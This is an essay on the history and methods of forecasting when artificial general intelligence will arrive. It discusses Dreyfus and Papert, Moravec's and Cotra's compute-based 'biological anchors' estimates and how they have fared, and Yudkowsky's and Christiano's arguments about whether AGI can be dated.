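Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, wrote the most detailed reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He separated three claims that he thought Dreyfus conflated: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs had already achieved. Papert thought the first claim was of little interest unless somebody could say where the limit was. The third depended heavily on the second, so he spent much of his effort denying that AI had stagnated.

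Papert complained that Dreyfus never explained how he measured progress, and that he relied on the earliest programs, mostly from an anthology published in 1963. That selection alone could make it look as if early success had led to nothing. Papert also thought Dreyfus was looking for the wrong kind of progress. In the first years of aviation, inventors built whole aeroplanes and flew them. By the 1960s, the people who solved the problems of supersonic airliners could neither build an aeroplane nor fly one. As AI matured, its researchers likewise worked on specialised technical problems, and an outsider who counted only impressive new machines would mistake this for a standstill. Even at the Wrights' first flight, which lasted twelve seconds, spectators could not see part of what made it important, a design that let the pilot control an unstable machine.

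Papert also objected to how Dreyfus treated quantities. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from small experiments on the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer a thousand or a million times larger might do. He had also written that checkers was easier for machines than chess because a checkers program could explore all possibilities up to twenty moves deep. At 7 moves per position, that is about 8 × 10^16 lines, and a computer examining a million a second would need some 2,500 years. Papert remarked that Dreyfus's theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous", and thought the difference between the two games was one of degree.

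Dreyfus had compared AI with spaceflight. He wrote that in 1959 a flight to the Moon was still science fiction and a machine that could read printed pages was supposedly imminent. More than five years later, he said, the Moon project was well under way and there was still no versatile print reader. Papert answered that the Moon project had about 10,000 times the research budget, and that a print reader had to be cheaper than a human typist, whereas nobody expected a Moon rocket to make a profit. He added that by 1968 customers could choose from several dozen kinds of print reader.

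Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. He later protested, correctly, that he was describing the programs of the time, not predicting what later ones could do. But he had also used their weakness as evidence that computers were near the limit of what they could do, and his loss was good evidence against that.

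Papert's reply made a strong case about stagnation but did not show how far away AGI was. He suspected that even a mildly intelligent robot would need more logic and knowledge than one programmer could supply, and so would require a large system and a lot of money and talent. This may explain the early failures better than Dreyfus's reason did. It also made the optimists' case harder to make, since nobody knew how large the system had to be.

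### Brooks and the unknown depth of gravity

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, updated the argument around 2020, when AI systems were far more useful than anything Dreyfus had criticised. He compared the research that began in 1956 to hot-air balloons, tethered kites and gliders, and deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on examples, to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expected deep learning to change the world as much as aeroplanes had. But he compared reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no aeroplane can do however much its builders improve it, so he thought it would require a new invention equivalent to the rocket.

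Brooks added that we don't know how deep our gravity well is, meaning how hard it is to leave the planet. For planets of the same density, surface gravity is proportional to diameter. He wrote that if the Earth were twice as wide, today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit, and if it were four times as wide, chemical rockets might never be enough. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have said whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon, because nobody knew how the energy in the fuel compared with the energy needed.

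This is a good account of what it means not to know the requirement. But Brooks also concluded that human-level AI would remain out of reach "for a long, long time", which does not follow. If nobody knows how much is required, it could be little. He acknowledges that he held his beliefs first and found the analogy afterwards, and the analogy assumes the main point in dispute, that achieving AGI is like reaching the Moon rather than, say, crossing the Atlantic. Even if it is, the history of aviation is not very discouraging. People reached the Moon 66 years after the first powered flight, well within the hundred years during which Brooks thought improvements to current methods would not be enough.

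### Unknown does not mean far

People who accept the first-step argument often make the same slip as Brooks. The argument shows that early success leaves the distance unknown, but they conclude that the distance is large, which needs separate evidence.

In the autumn of 1902, the Wright brothers were making glides at Kitty Hawk without an engine or propellers, and powered flight was only fourteen months away. A sceptic could still reasonably have called gliding downhill into the wind the easy case, pointed out that earlier attempts at powered flight had failed, and denied that longer glides showed powered flight was close. The Wrights could judge the distance better because they had measured the forces on their wings and could calculate roughly how much power they needed. They knew what remained to be done, so the second premise did not apply to them.

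In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, simple networks of artificial neurons that learned to tell patterns apart. He made extravagant claims for them, but they soon struggled with harder tasks. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not compute certain functions without becoming impractically large. They had no such proof for networks with more layers, but reported an "intuitive judgment" that the extension was sterile. By 1970, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus's *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, neural network research had shrunk to a few lonely, underfunded efforts. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks with many layers. Minsky and Papert made much the same mistake about perceptrons that Papert had accused Dreyfus of making when Dreyfus took the failures of small early experiments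 as a sign of a nearby limit.

In 1970 the perceptron's record was much like that of Newell and Simon's rule-based programs. Both had solved easy problems and struggled with harder ones. Nobody could have told from those results alone which approach would eventually lead further, or that it would take some forty years and vastly larger computers.

The claim that early success tells us nothing is also too strong. Before 1956 a reasonable person could doubt that a machine would ever prove a theorem, and the Logic Theorist removed that doubt by proving several. Such a result should make AGI seem somewhat more likely to be possible, and it rules out a few reasons for expecting a very long wait, but it can't show whether the wait will be twenty years or a hundred.

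### Dreyfus's other claim

Besides his argument about forecasts, Dreyfus argued that digital computers could not do many of the things people do, however long researchers worked. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and thought one was totally intractable for such machines. This area covered everyday activity in which the rules and relevant facts are not fixed in advance, including using natural language, answering riddles and recognising varied or distorted patterns. He wrote that progress there would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

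Dreyfus's reason was that a digital computer handles only separate, explicit pieces of information, while endless facts might matter in ordinary life. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past results. But it may also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine that checked every possibility would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. Dreyfus thought that people keep these possibilities at the edge of their awareness without examining them one by one. Papert replied that people miss decisive facts too, so this did not show that a machine must do worse.

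Bar-Hillel (1960) had made a similar claim about translation, in an appendix to his review. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," in a story about a child who looks for his toy box and finds it. The reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel held that no imaginable program would let a computer work this out. The computer would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, which he considered too fanciful to discuss. As late as 1995, the translation researcher Elliott Macklovitch still sided with him, in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* (1996).

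The AI systems of 2026 show that these claims were wrong. They run on digital computers, and they translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly, answer riddles, recognise distorted images and hold conversations on almost any subject. They have also proved important theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. About fifty years after the field began, Minsky said in an interview for Web of Stories that no program he knew of understood in any deep sense why you can pull something with a string but not push it. Current systems explain this easily. People still disagree about whether they understand it as a child does, but Dreyfus had denied that digital computers could even match the behaviour.

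Dreyfus was closer to the truth about the methods of his time. Today's systems learn from enormous collections of examples instead of searching through rules and facts that programmers wrote down. The Dreyfus brothers had defended neural networks in their essay as an approach that the field abandoned too early. In 1965, Dreyfus had conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate a device that worked like a brain, but he dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. Neural networks turned out not to need the brain's exact equations, and computers became fast enough to train them.

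## The view that growth in computing power sets the date

Some forecasters have tried to predict when AGI will arrive without judging how clever the latest programs are. They assume that progress depends mainly on how much computing researchers can afford, so they estimate how much computing the human brain does and work out when an affordable machine will match it. This gives them an estimate of the computing AGI requires, which the optimists of 1960 lacked. On this view, the early programs stalled because the computers of the time were far too weak for intelligence, perhaps by a factor of a hundred million.

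### How fast computing grew

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 ways of calculating, from a clerk with a pencil to the personal computers of 2006, by what it cost to do a standard amount of calculation. Until about 1944 machines improved by only around 3 per cent a year. Then the cost began to fall much faster:

| Period | Time for the cost of computing to halve |
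|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months |

Over the first two decades of electronic computing, the cost of computing halved about every 19 months, falling roughly 6,400-fold. This early rate was a good guide to the next forty years. Progress slowed in the 1970s and sped up after 1985, but from 1965 to 2006 the cost halved every 17 months on average. An extrapolation made in 1940 would have been much less accurate, because the earlier record showed no sign of the coming break in the trend. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

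Moore's law is narrower than this trend, though people often use the name for both. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. By 1965 the cost of a calculation had already been falling quickly for twenty years, while engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors.

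### From the retina to the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early estimate of the requirement. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is fairly well understood and robot vision programs do something similar. His calculation, as Moravec (1998) set it out in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, goes like this:

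1. A human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS.
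4. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of this, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and nobody would tie one up to do what a person can do. The date that matters is when 100 million MIPS costs about $1,000.

Moravec expected that to happen in the 2020s. He reported that computers had doubled in power every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. A typical AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS to run on, which left between 17 and 18 doublings to go. These would end in about 2016 if power doubled every 12 months, 2024 if it doubled every 18 months and 2033 if it doubled every two years.

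Moravec had published an earlier version of the forecast in his book *Mind Children* (1988), with an estimate of the brain's computing power that was ten times lower. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) treated that version as a failed prediction of human-level AI by 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the essay and quoted Moravec's original forecast, which was about hardware. It said that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's computing power before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) notes that computing power had reached the level Moravec projected for 2010 by 2008.

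Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate, and the machine was about as good as Kasparov. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could effectively apply only a thirtieth of his brain's computing power to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, and a tenth or a three-hundredth would have seemed just as plausible.

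The computer scientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina may be a poor sample of the brain, since it is flat and highly specialised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. His rough count of signals between groups of neurons gave 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times the retina-based estimate. A hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings, so his figure delays the date by only about seven years if computing power doubles every year, and by about 13 if it doubles every two years.

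### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec also had an explanation for AI's slow progress after 1960. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers used the gains to buy cheaper machines. In the 1960s they worked on computers costing a few million dollars. By the mid-1980s a workstation with about the same power cost $10,000, and by 1990 a 1 MIPS personal computer cost $1,000.

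After 1990 the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Chess is a useful comparison because computer companies kept lending chess programmers their best machines. Chess programs improved steadily through the decades when much of AI research seemed stuck.

The economist Robin Hanson asked why, if computing power sets the pace, the field should not dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations reach AGI in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have powerful enough machines by year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error. In doing so, he conceded that fast enough hardware alone does not fix the date.

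Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's examples came from fields such as vision and speech, which many researchers had avoided because they thought those fields needed more computing. They worked instead on problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew, and faster machines might not help with those. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing and knowledge, but he did not show that more computing would supply the knowledge. Later events favoured him, since today's language models use computing power to acquire knowledge by training on huge collections of text.

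### Kurzweil's date and Cotra's anchors

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the most famous forecast of this type. In 1999 he predicted that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and he has kept to that date. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy computing power equal to a human brain's by about 2023. He allowed the remaining years for developing the software, which he thought would come partly from studying the brain.

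Both men mainly asked when a machine could run a program as powerful as a brain. If that program is a neural network, training it takes far more computing than running it. Moravec knew that training would need bigger machines, and suggested factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times the power of a robot's. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, centred her 2020 forecast on training. Her figures imply that Moravec's factory computer would need hundreds of millions of years to do it.

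Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is not the same as AGI, though Alexander thinks such AI would probably have to be about as smart as people. She measured computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A colleague, Joe Carlsmith, had estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Cotra took about 10^15 and multiplied it by ten because she assumed engineers' designs would be less efficient than evolution's.

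She then needed the cost of training a network that size. One unknown was the horizon, meaning how long the system has to act before anyone can tell how well it did. A slot machine shows its result in a second, but a new company may take ten years. Each step from minutes to hours to years multiplied the training cost by about a thousand. Because she was unsure of this approach, she added three other brain anchors, which are estimates of the computing AGI needs that start from the human brain or its evolution:

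| Anchor | Training needed with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10^36 | 15% |
| One human childhood | 10^24 | 5% |
| All of animal evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| Network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |

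She left the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that none of these would be enough. The childhood figure is the brain's 10^15 FLOP a second multiplied by about 10^9 seconds of growing up. For evolution, she multiplied the 10^16 seconds that animals with neurons have existed by 10^20 animals alive at a time and 10^5 FLOP a second for each. The last number is for a nematode, a tiny worm, because worms are so numerous that larger animals barely change the total.

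In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^33 would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that three trends would close the gap:

- the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years;
- better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years;
- the largest sum anyone would spend on a training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of about 1 per cent of national income.

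The forecast date is when the rising budget can cover the falling cost. Cotra estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

The median date was surprisingly stable, even though the anchors differed by a factor of 10^17. Alexander changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, lowered economic growth, assumed faster algorithmic progress and slowed the fall in prices, all at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But it moved so little partly because some of these changes offset others, so the result does not show that an error in any single input would have little effect.

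### Watts and ships

Yudkowsky's main objection was that brains and machines work too differently for us to infer what a machine needs from what a brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI must use 20 watts, or that it would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with that much power. Yudkowsky thought comparing their computing power was no better, and seemed better only because we know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

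Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if the evidence for it resembled the evidence for computing. He would need to see that AI had improved steadily as its power use grew, that insect-like abilities had appeared at roughly an insect's power consumption, and that no better measure was available. This is a good answer to the charge that the comparison is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the figure for the brain is the right one. A machine could improve steadily with more computing and reach human level at a thousandth of that figure, or at a thousand times it.

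Alexander made a similar objection with a parody. In 1858, when the Great Eastern, a steamship more than 200 metres long, is launched, a scientist wants to know when ships will travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so he assumes a ship must be as big as the Moon to do the same. He puts the Moon's diameter at 350 kilometres, about a tenth of the true value, so ships must become 1,750 times longer. That takes 10.8 doublings. At 18 years per doubling, ships reach the required length in 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. Alexander admits that he fudged the numbers to get that year.

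The rocket that took astronauts to the Moon in 1969 was about half as long as the Great Eastern. As in Brooks's comparison with aeroplanes, reaching space took a new kind of engine, and building longer ships did not help. If AGI also depends mainly on an idea that nobody has had yet, a chart of computing power is of little use in predicting when it will arrive.

Cotra answered that computing power can partly make up for a lack of understanding. With enough of it, researchers who understood nothing about intelligence could simulate evolution until intelligence emerged. Better ideas reduce the computing this search needs, and her model already counted that reduction as algorithmic progress. Alexander's Victorian argues similarly that people could always reach space by standing a large enough ship on its end and climbing it, so shipbuilders are only looking for a more efficient way.

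I think the comparison with ships is unfair to forecasts made in 2020, though fairer to earlier ones.

Ships never showed any sign of leaving the water as they got longer, but by 2020 neural networks had been improving predictably for years as researchers gave them more computing power. Nobody had evidence of that kind in 1960.

Yudkowsky also doubted that steady algorithmic progress could substitute for new ideas. Cotra's rate implied that algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. The methods of 2006 should then have matched any 2021 system if given 50 times its computing power, but in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers. He expected new approaches to bring AGI well before 2050. Defenders of Cotra's forecast could reply that a missing idea might just as easily delay AGI, as missing ideas had delayed AI progress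 in the past.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the essay, argued that computing still deserved the most attention, because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. More computing also lets people run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms. Christiano offered some evidence from chess. With modern software, the winner of the 1995 computer championship could have won using about a fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more by this measure. But he added that software mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, which the old programs could not realistically have done on any hardware.

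Karnofsky accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. The title of his essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, indicates that he wanted limits on the plausible dates more than a single year. Even those limits depend on an assumption, since evolution's 10^41 FLOP is an upper limit only if researchers could set up a search at least as good as evolution's.

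### How the forecasts have fared

Moravec's hardware forecast was about right. By the mid-2020s, a graphics processor costing around $1,000 could match his estimate for the brain, on the order of 10^14 operations a second, at least for the simple arithmetic that neural networks use. AGI had not arrived by then, and companies train the leading AI systems in data centres that cost billions of dollars. Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029 is still to come, and it no longer looks unusually early.

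Cotra's median now looks too late. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, rechecked her inputs using a review by John Crox and measurements from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had been fairly close on spending and the price of computing, but had left out the growing length of training runs. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she estimated at about 30 per cent a year when it was about 200 per cent.

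Together, more computing and better algorithms had multiplied what a training run could achieve by 10.7 each year. Alexander says that Cotra expected 3.6, but her long-run rates multiply out to only about 2.4. At that rate, it would take about 27 years to make the progress that the measured rate produces in ten. When Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's later model of the same type, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

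Cotra warned that she had spent the least time on this input. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which showed that the computing needed to match a 2012 result had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on general abilities than on a narrow test. Later research showed that efficiency improves much faster on the hardest tasks, where more remains to be discovered. The blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed how little evidence this input rested on, though his main complaint was about Moore's law.

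Alexander concludes that the method was sound and one bad number spoiled the result. He argues that the strange anchors at either end cancel out, leaving the sensible ones in the middle. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disputes his conclusion. It compares his reasoning to that of an economist who allows for both the Second Coming and the arrival of generous aliens and ends up with a normal growth forecast. The extremes may cancel, but including them is a reason to distrust whoever produced the estimates in the middle.

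The reply also argues that AI progress sped up partly because systems now use much more computing while working on an answer, which Cotra had not modelled. A commenter answered that this change gave roughly two years of extra progress, but that the extra computing soon costs more than hiring people, so it mattered less than the growth in training.

Only the growth rates have been properly tested so far. Nobody has built an AGI, so nobody knows how much computing the first one will take, and the corrected date of 2030 still depends on the anchors. The lowest anchor, based on a human childhood, has already failed. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, some twenty times that anchor, and it was not AGI. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* keeps the same trends in spending, prices and algorithms but uses a different method, without the brain anchors,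 to estimate how much computing AGI would need.

### A hardware forecast made in 1960

Suppose a forecaster in 1960 had ignored the programs and followed the hardware. By Moravec's account, a few million dollars then bought a good fraction of a MIPS, so 1 MIPS cost perhaps $5 million and $1,000 bought a five-thousandth of one. Reaching 100 million MIPS for $1,000 would take a 500-billion-fold improvement, or about 39 doublings. At the early rate of one every 19 months, this gives

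39 × 19 months ≈ 62 years

and a date of about 2022. That is much better than Simon's 1980.

But the forecaster would have needed Moravec's figure for the brain, which came from decades of work on robot vision that had not yet been done. The best-known figures at the time were Turing's estimates of storage. If storage had also doubled every 19 months from its 1950 level, machines would have reached his range for the brain, 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, between 1966 and 1992.

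The date also depends on the assumed price. A forecaster who used Moravec's figure but thought a government would pay $10 million for the first AGI would have needed 13 fewer doublings and given a date of about 2001. The calculation also leaves out training and assumes that AI researchers would use the extra computing as it became available, which they mostly did not do for thirty years.

A forecaster relying on hardware would therefore probably also have predicted too early a date, though by a smaller margin than the most optimistic founders. Comparing computers with the brain would have been more useful as a warning. Anyone who took the upper end of Turing's range seriously could see that the computers playing checkers had a tiny fraction of the brain's capacity, and so had reason to expect a long wait however well they played. Turing himself drew the opposite conclusion, because he guessed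 that a machine would need only a small part of the brain's capacity.

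## The view that AGI can be foreseen but not dated

Moravec and Cotra both thought they could use the brain's computing capacity to estimate when AGI would arrive. Yudkowsky doesn't doubt that AGI will arrive, but he rejects that inference. His essay on brain anchors opens with an invented conversation between Moravec and himself, set in 1988. In it, Yudkowsky calls AGI one of the rare new things that people can safely predict, because researchers keep working on the problem, they make slow progress, and human brains show that it has a solution. He thinks the date is much harder to predict and that people almost never get the timing of a new technology right until it is about two years away, often not even then.

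### Three factors and one graph

According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI depends on three things:

- the computing power available, which people can measure and which has grown steadily;
- knowledge of algorithms and of how thinking works, whose progress is much harder to measure;
- the computing power that AGI requires at any given level of that knowledge, about which we know almost nothing.

Call the available computing power in year *t* C(t), the state of knowledge K(t), and the requirement at that state R(K). AGI becomes possible in the first year when

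**C(t) ≥ R(K(t))**

Moravec had a graph of C and used the brain to estimate a single, fixed requirement, R. But R falls as people learn more, and he had no graph of how much they would learn or how far R would fall.

Yudkowsky is confident that someone who knew enough could build a mind as powerful as a human one with less computing power than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can do a billion steps a second, one after another. A fast machine that works one step at a time can imitate a slow one that works in parallel, but the reverse is not generally possible. This is a reason to expect the requirement to be below the brain's level, but it doesn't help predict when anyone will know enough to build such a mind.

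He illustrates the problem with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science: every 18 months, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point. Even if aliens assured us that the law was exactly true, we would know only that the danger was growing, not when the Earth would end, because nobody knows today's minimum.

Yudkowsky allowed an exception in a 2021 debate, which he, Christiano and Cotra published as a transcript. He accepted that people can sometimes date an event if it lies on a steady graph, they know which level of the graph corresponds to it, and that level is not far off compared with the length of the record. AGI doesn't meet these conditions because nobody knows which level corresponds to it.

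### How faster growth narrows the range

Yudkowsky says that ignorance of any one factor is enough to invalidate the whole prediction. That is too strong if the available computing power grows exponentially and the forecaster can put some limits on the requirement. The range of possible dates is then

**latest date − earliest date = log2(highest requirement / lowest requirement) × doubling time**

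Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec makes a version of this defence, arguing that two tenfold errors in the same direction would move the date by only about seven years. If the computing power required is uncertain by a factor of a million, the highest value is about twenty doublings above the lowest. That means 40 years of uncertainty if computing power doubles every two years, but only ten if it doubles every six months.

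| Doubling time | Requirement uncertain by a factor of 1,000 | By a million | By a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |
| 19 months (1945–1965) | 16 years | 32 years | 63 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 3.5 months | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |

The last row corresponds to the 10.7-fold annual improvement that Alexander reported for recent training runs. Because that figure includes gains from better algorithms, it measures part of what Yudkowsky thought was too hard to graph. A forecaster in 2026 could know as little about the requirement as one in 1965 and still have a range of dates about a fifth as wide.

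This helps only if fast growth lasts. Suppose computing power doubles every six months for five years, and then companies run short of money and growth slows to one doubling every two years. The first ten doublings take five years and the next ten take twenty, so a millionfold uncertainty again spans 25 years. The calculation also assumes that the true requirement lies within the forecaster's limits.

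### Wright, Fermi and Rutherford

Yudkowsky supports his claim about dates with stories of experts who were wrong shortly before a breakthrough. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and that Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Wright flew in 1903, and Fermi produced the chain reaction in 1942.

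Wilbur Wright told this story himself in a speech in Paris in November 1908, and said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. He had made the forecast after a discouraging summer in which the brothers' new glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. That autumn they tested about 200 model wings in a wind tunnel and found that the published figures they had relied on were wrong. Wilbur was the person best placed to judge, and he was wrong by almost half a century, but he made the forecast just before he took measurements that would have better informed it.

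Fermi's case is weaker. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Fermi was estimating the odds that a chain reaction could happen at all, not when it would happen. Nobody had yet measured whether a splitting uranium atom releases enough neutrons to split others. Experiments in New York and Paris soon showed that it probably does, and Fermi changed his mind. That a chain reaction turned out to be possible is only weak evidence that he had judged badly, since about one in ten events given a ten per cent chance should happen.

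Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, is another common example. In September 1933 he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The first chain reaction came nine years later. Rutherford was discussing the method of his day, which was to fire protons at atoms, and he was right about it. Nearly all the protons missed, so experimenters put in far more energy than they got out. Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of another method, in which each reaction would release the neutrons that set off the next. This supports Yudkowsky's view better than Fermi's example does, because what was missing was an idea, and nobody could have predicted it from a chart of proton experiments.

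People remember these stories because the experts were wrong. They are less likely to remember when an expert said "fifty years" and the technology took fifty years or never came. Some forecasts about the same technologies were also good. Yudkowsky writes that people foresaw nuclear weapons but not nuclear weapons in 1945. But in November 1941, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the physicist Arthur Compton, advised that bombs could be available in significant quantity within three or four years if the country made every possible effort. The first test came three years and eight months later. The committee could only estimate that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, but it knew what the obstacle was and how much industrial effort might overcome it.

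People also predict advances too early, even over short periods. *2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts for 2025. One was an offer to bet up to $100,000 that a form of AGI would arrive by December, and another gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward. Neither happened that year, but OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, less than a year after the forecast's deadline.

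### Whether discoveries can be predicted

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason for doubt in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His targets were theories, such as Marxism, that claimed to predict the course of history. He argued that:

1. the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history;
2. nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow;
3. therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

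Popper supported the second step by writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it. If AGI depends on an undiscovered idea, nobody can now describe that idea and estimate how long it will take to implement.

But people can sometimes predict when they will learn something. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to sequence the whole human genome in fifteen years. They knew that it was about three billion letters long, and they had a method for reading it. They finished in 2003. Popper's argument is therefore strongest when the method is missing. Forecasters disagree partly about whether AGI is more like sequencing a genome or like thinking of the chain reaction.

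### Forecasts about twenty years ahead

If nobody can date AGI, published dates should carry little information. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 forecasts of human-level AI and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the forecast. Old forecasts that had already failed looked much like new ones. One would expect this pattern if forecasters chose a wait short enough to be exciting but long enough that they would not soon be proved wrong, whatever the state of the technology.

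Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' forecasts looked no different from other people's. In 2016 Grace found that this result came from a spreadsheet error. They had used a column that recorded how someone had arrived at a forecast, for example by appealing to an expert's authority, instead of one that recorded whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, researchers working directly on AGI turned out to have given earlier dates than other AI researchers, though this doesn't show that either group was right.

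The cluster around twenty years does not depend on that column, but it has other problems. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to publish a date, and the collection mixes forecasts of different things. The typical wait has not stayed at twenty years either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of the 421 people who entered a forecasting survey expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90 per cent expected it by 2040. Most had joined through social media and an AI newsletter, so they may have been unusually optimistic about AI progress.

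### Whether weaker versions give a warning

Christiano thinks that before developers build AGI, they will build a slightly worse AI that is already very useful. In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he defended the forecast that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If he is right, people should see AGI coming several years ahead by tracking how useful AI systems are.

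Yudkowsky replied that a weaker version can exist without giving useful notice. Before Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, there was one that almost could, but it existed "one hour earlier". The reason is mathematical. Let *k* be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. While *k* is below 1, a single fission leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

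fissions. That is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. At 1 the reaction sustains itself, and above 1 it grows. An improvement of a fraction of a per cent can therefore separate a reactor that dies down from one that runs away. Yudkowsky expects something similar once an AI can improve its own design.

The reactor supports Christiano too, because Fermi's team was not surprised. As the physicists added layers of graphite and uranium, they measured the neutrons and plotted a quantity based on the reciprocal of the count. This quantity fell smoothly towards zero, so they could work out in advance which layer would be enough for a self-sustaining chain reaction. They had a good measure and knew from theory exactly which value mattered. AI researchers have many measures of progress, but no theory that identifies the value at which AGI begins.

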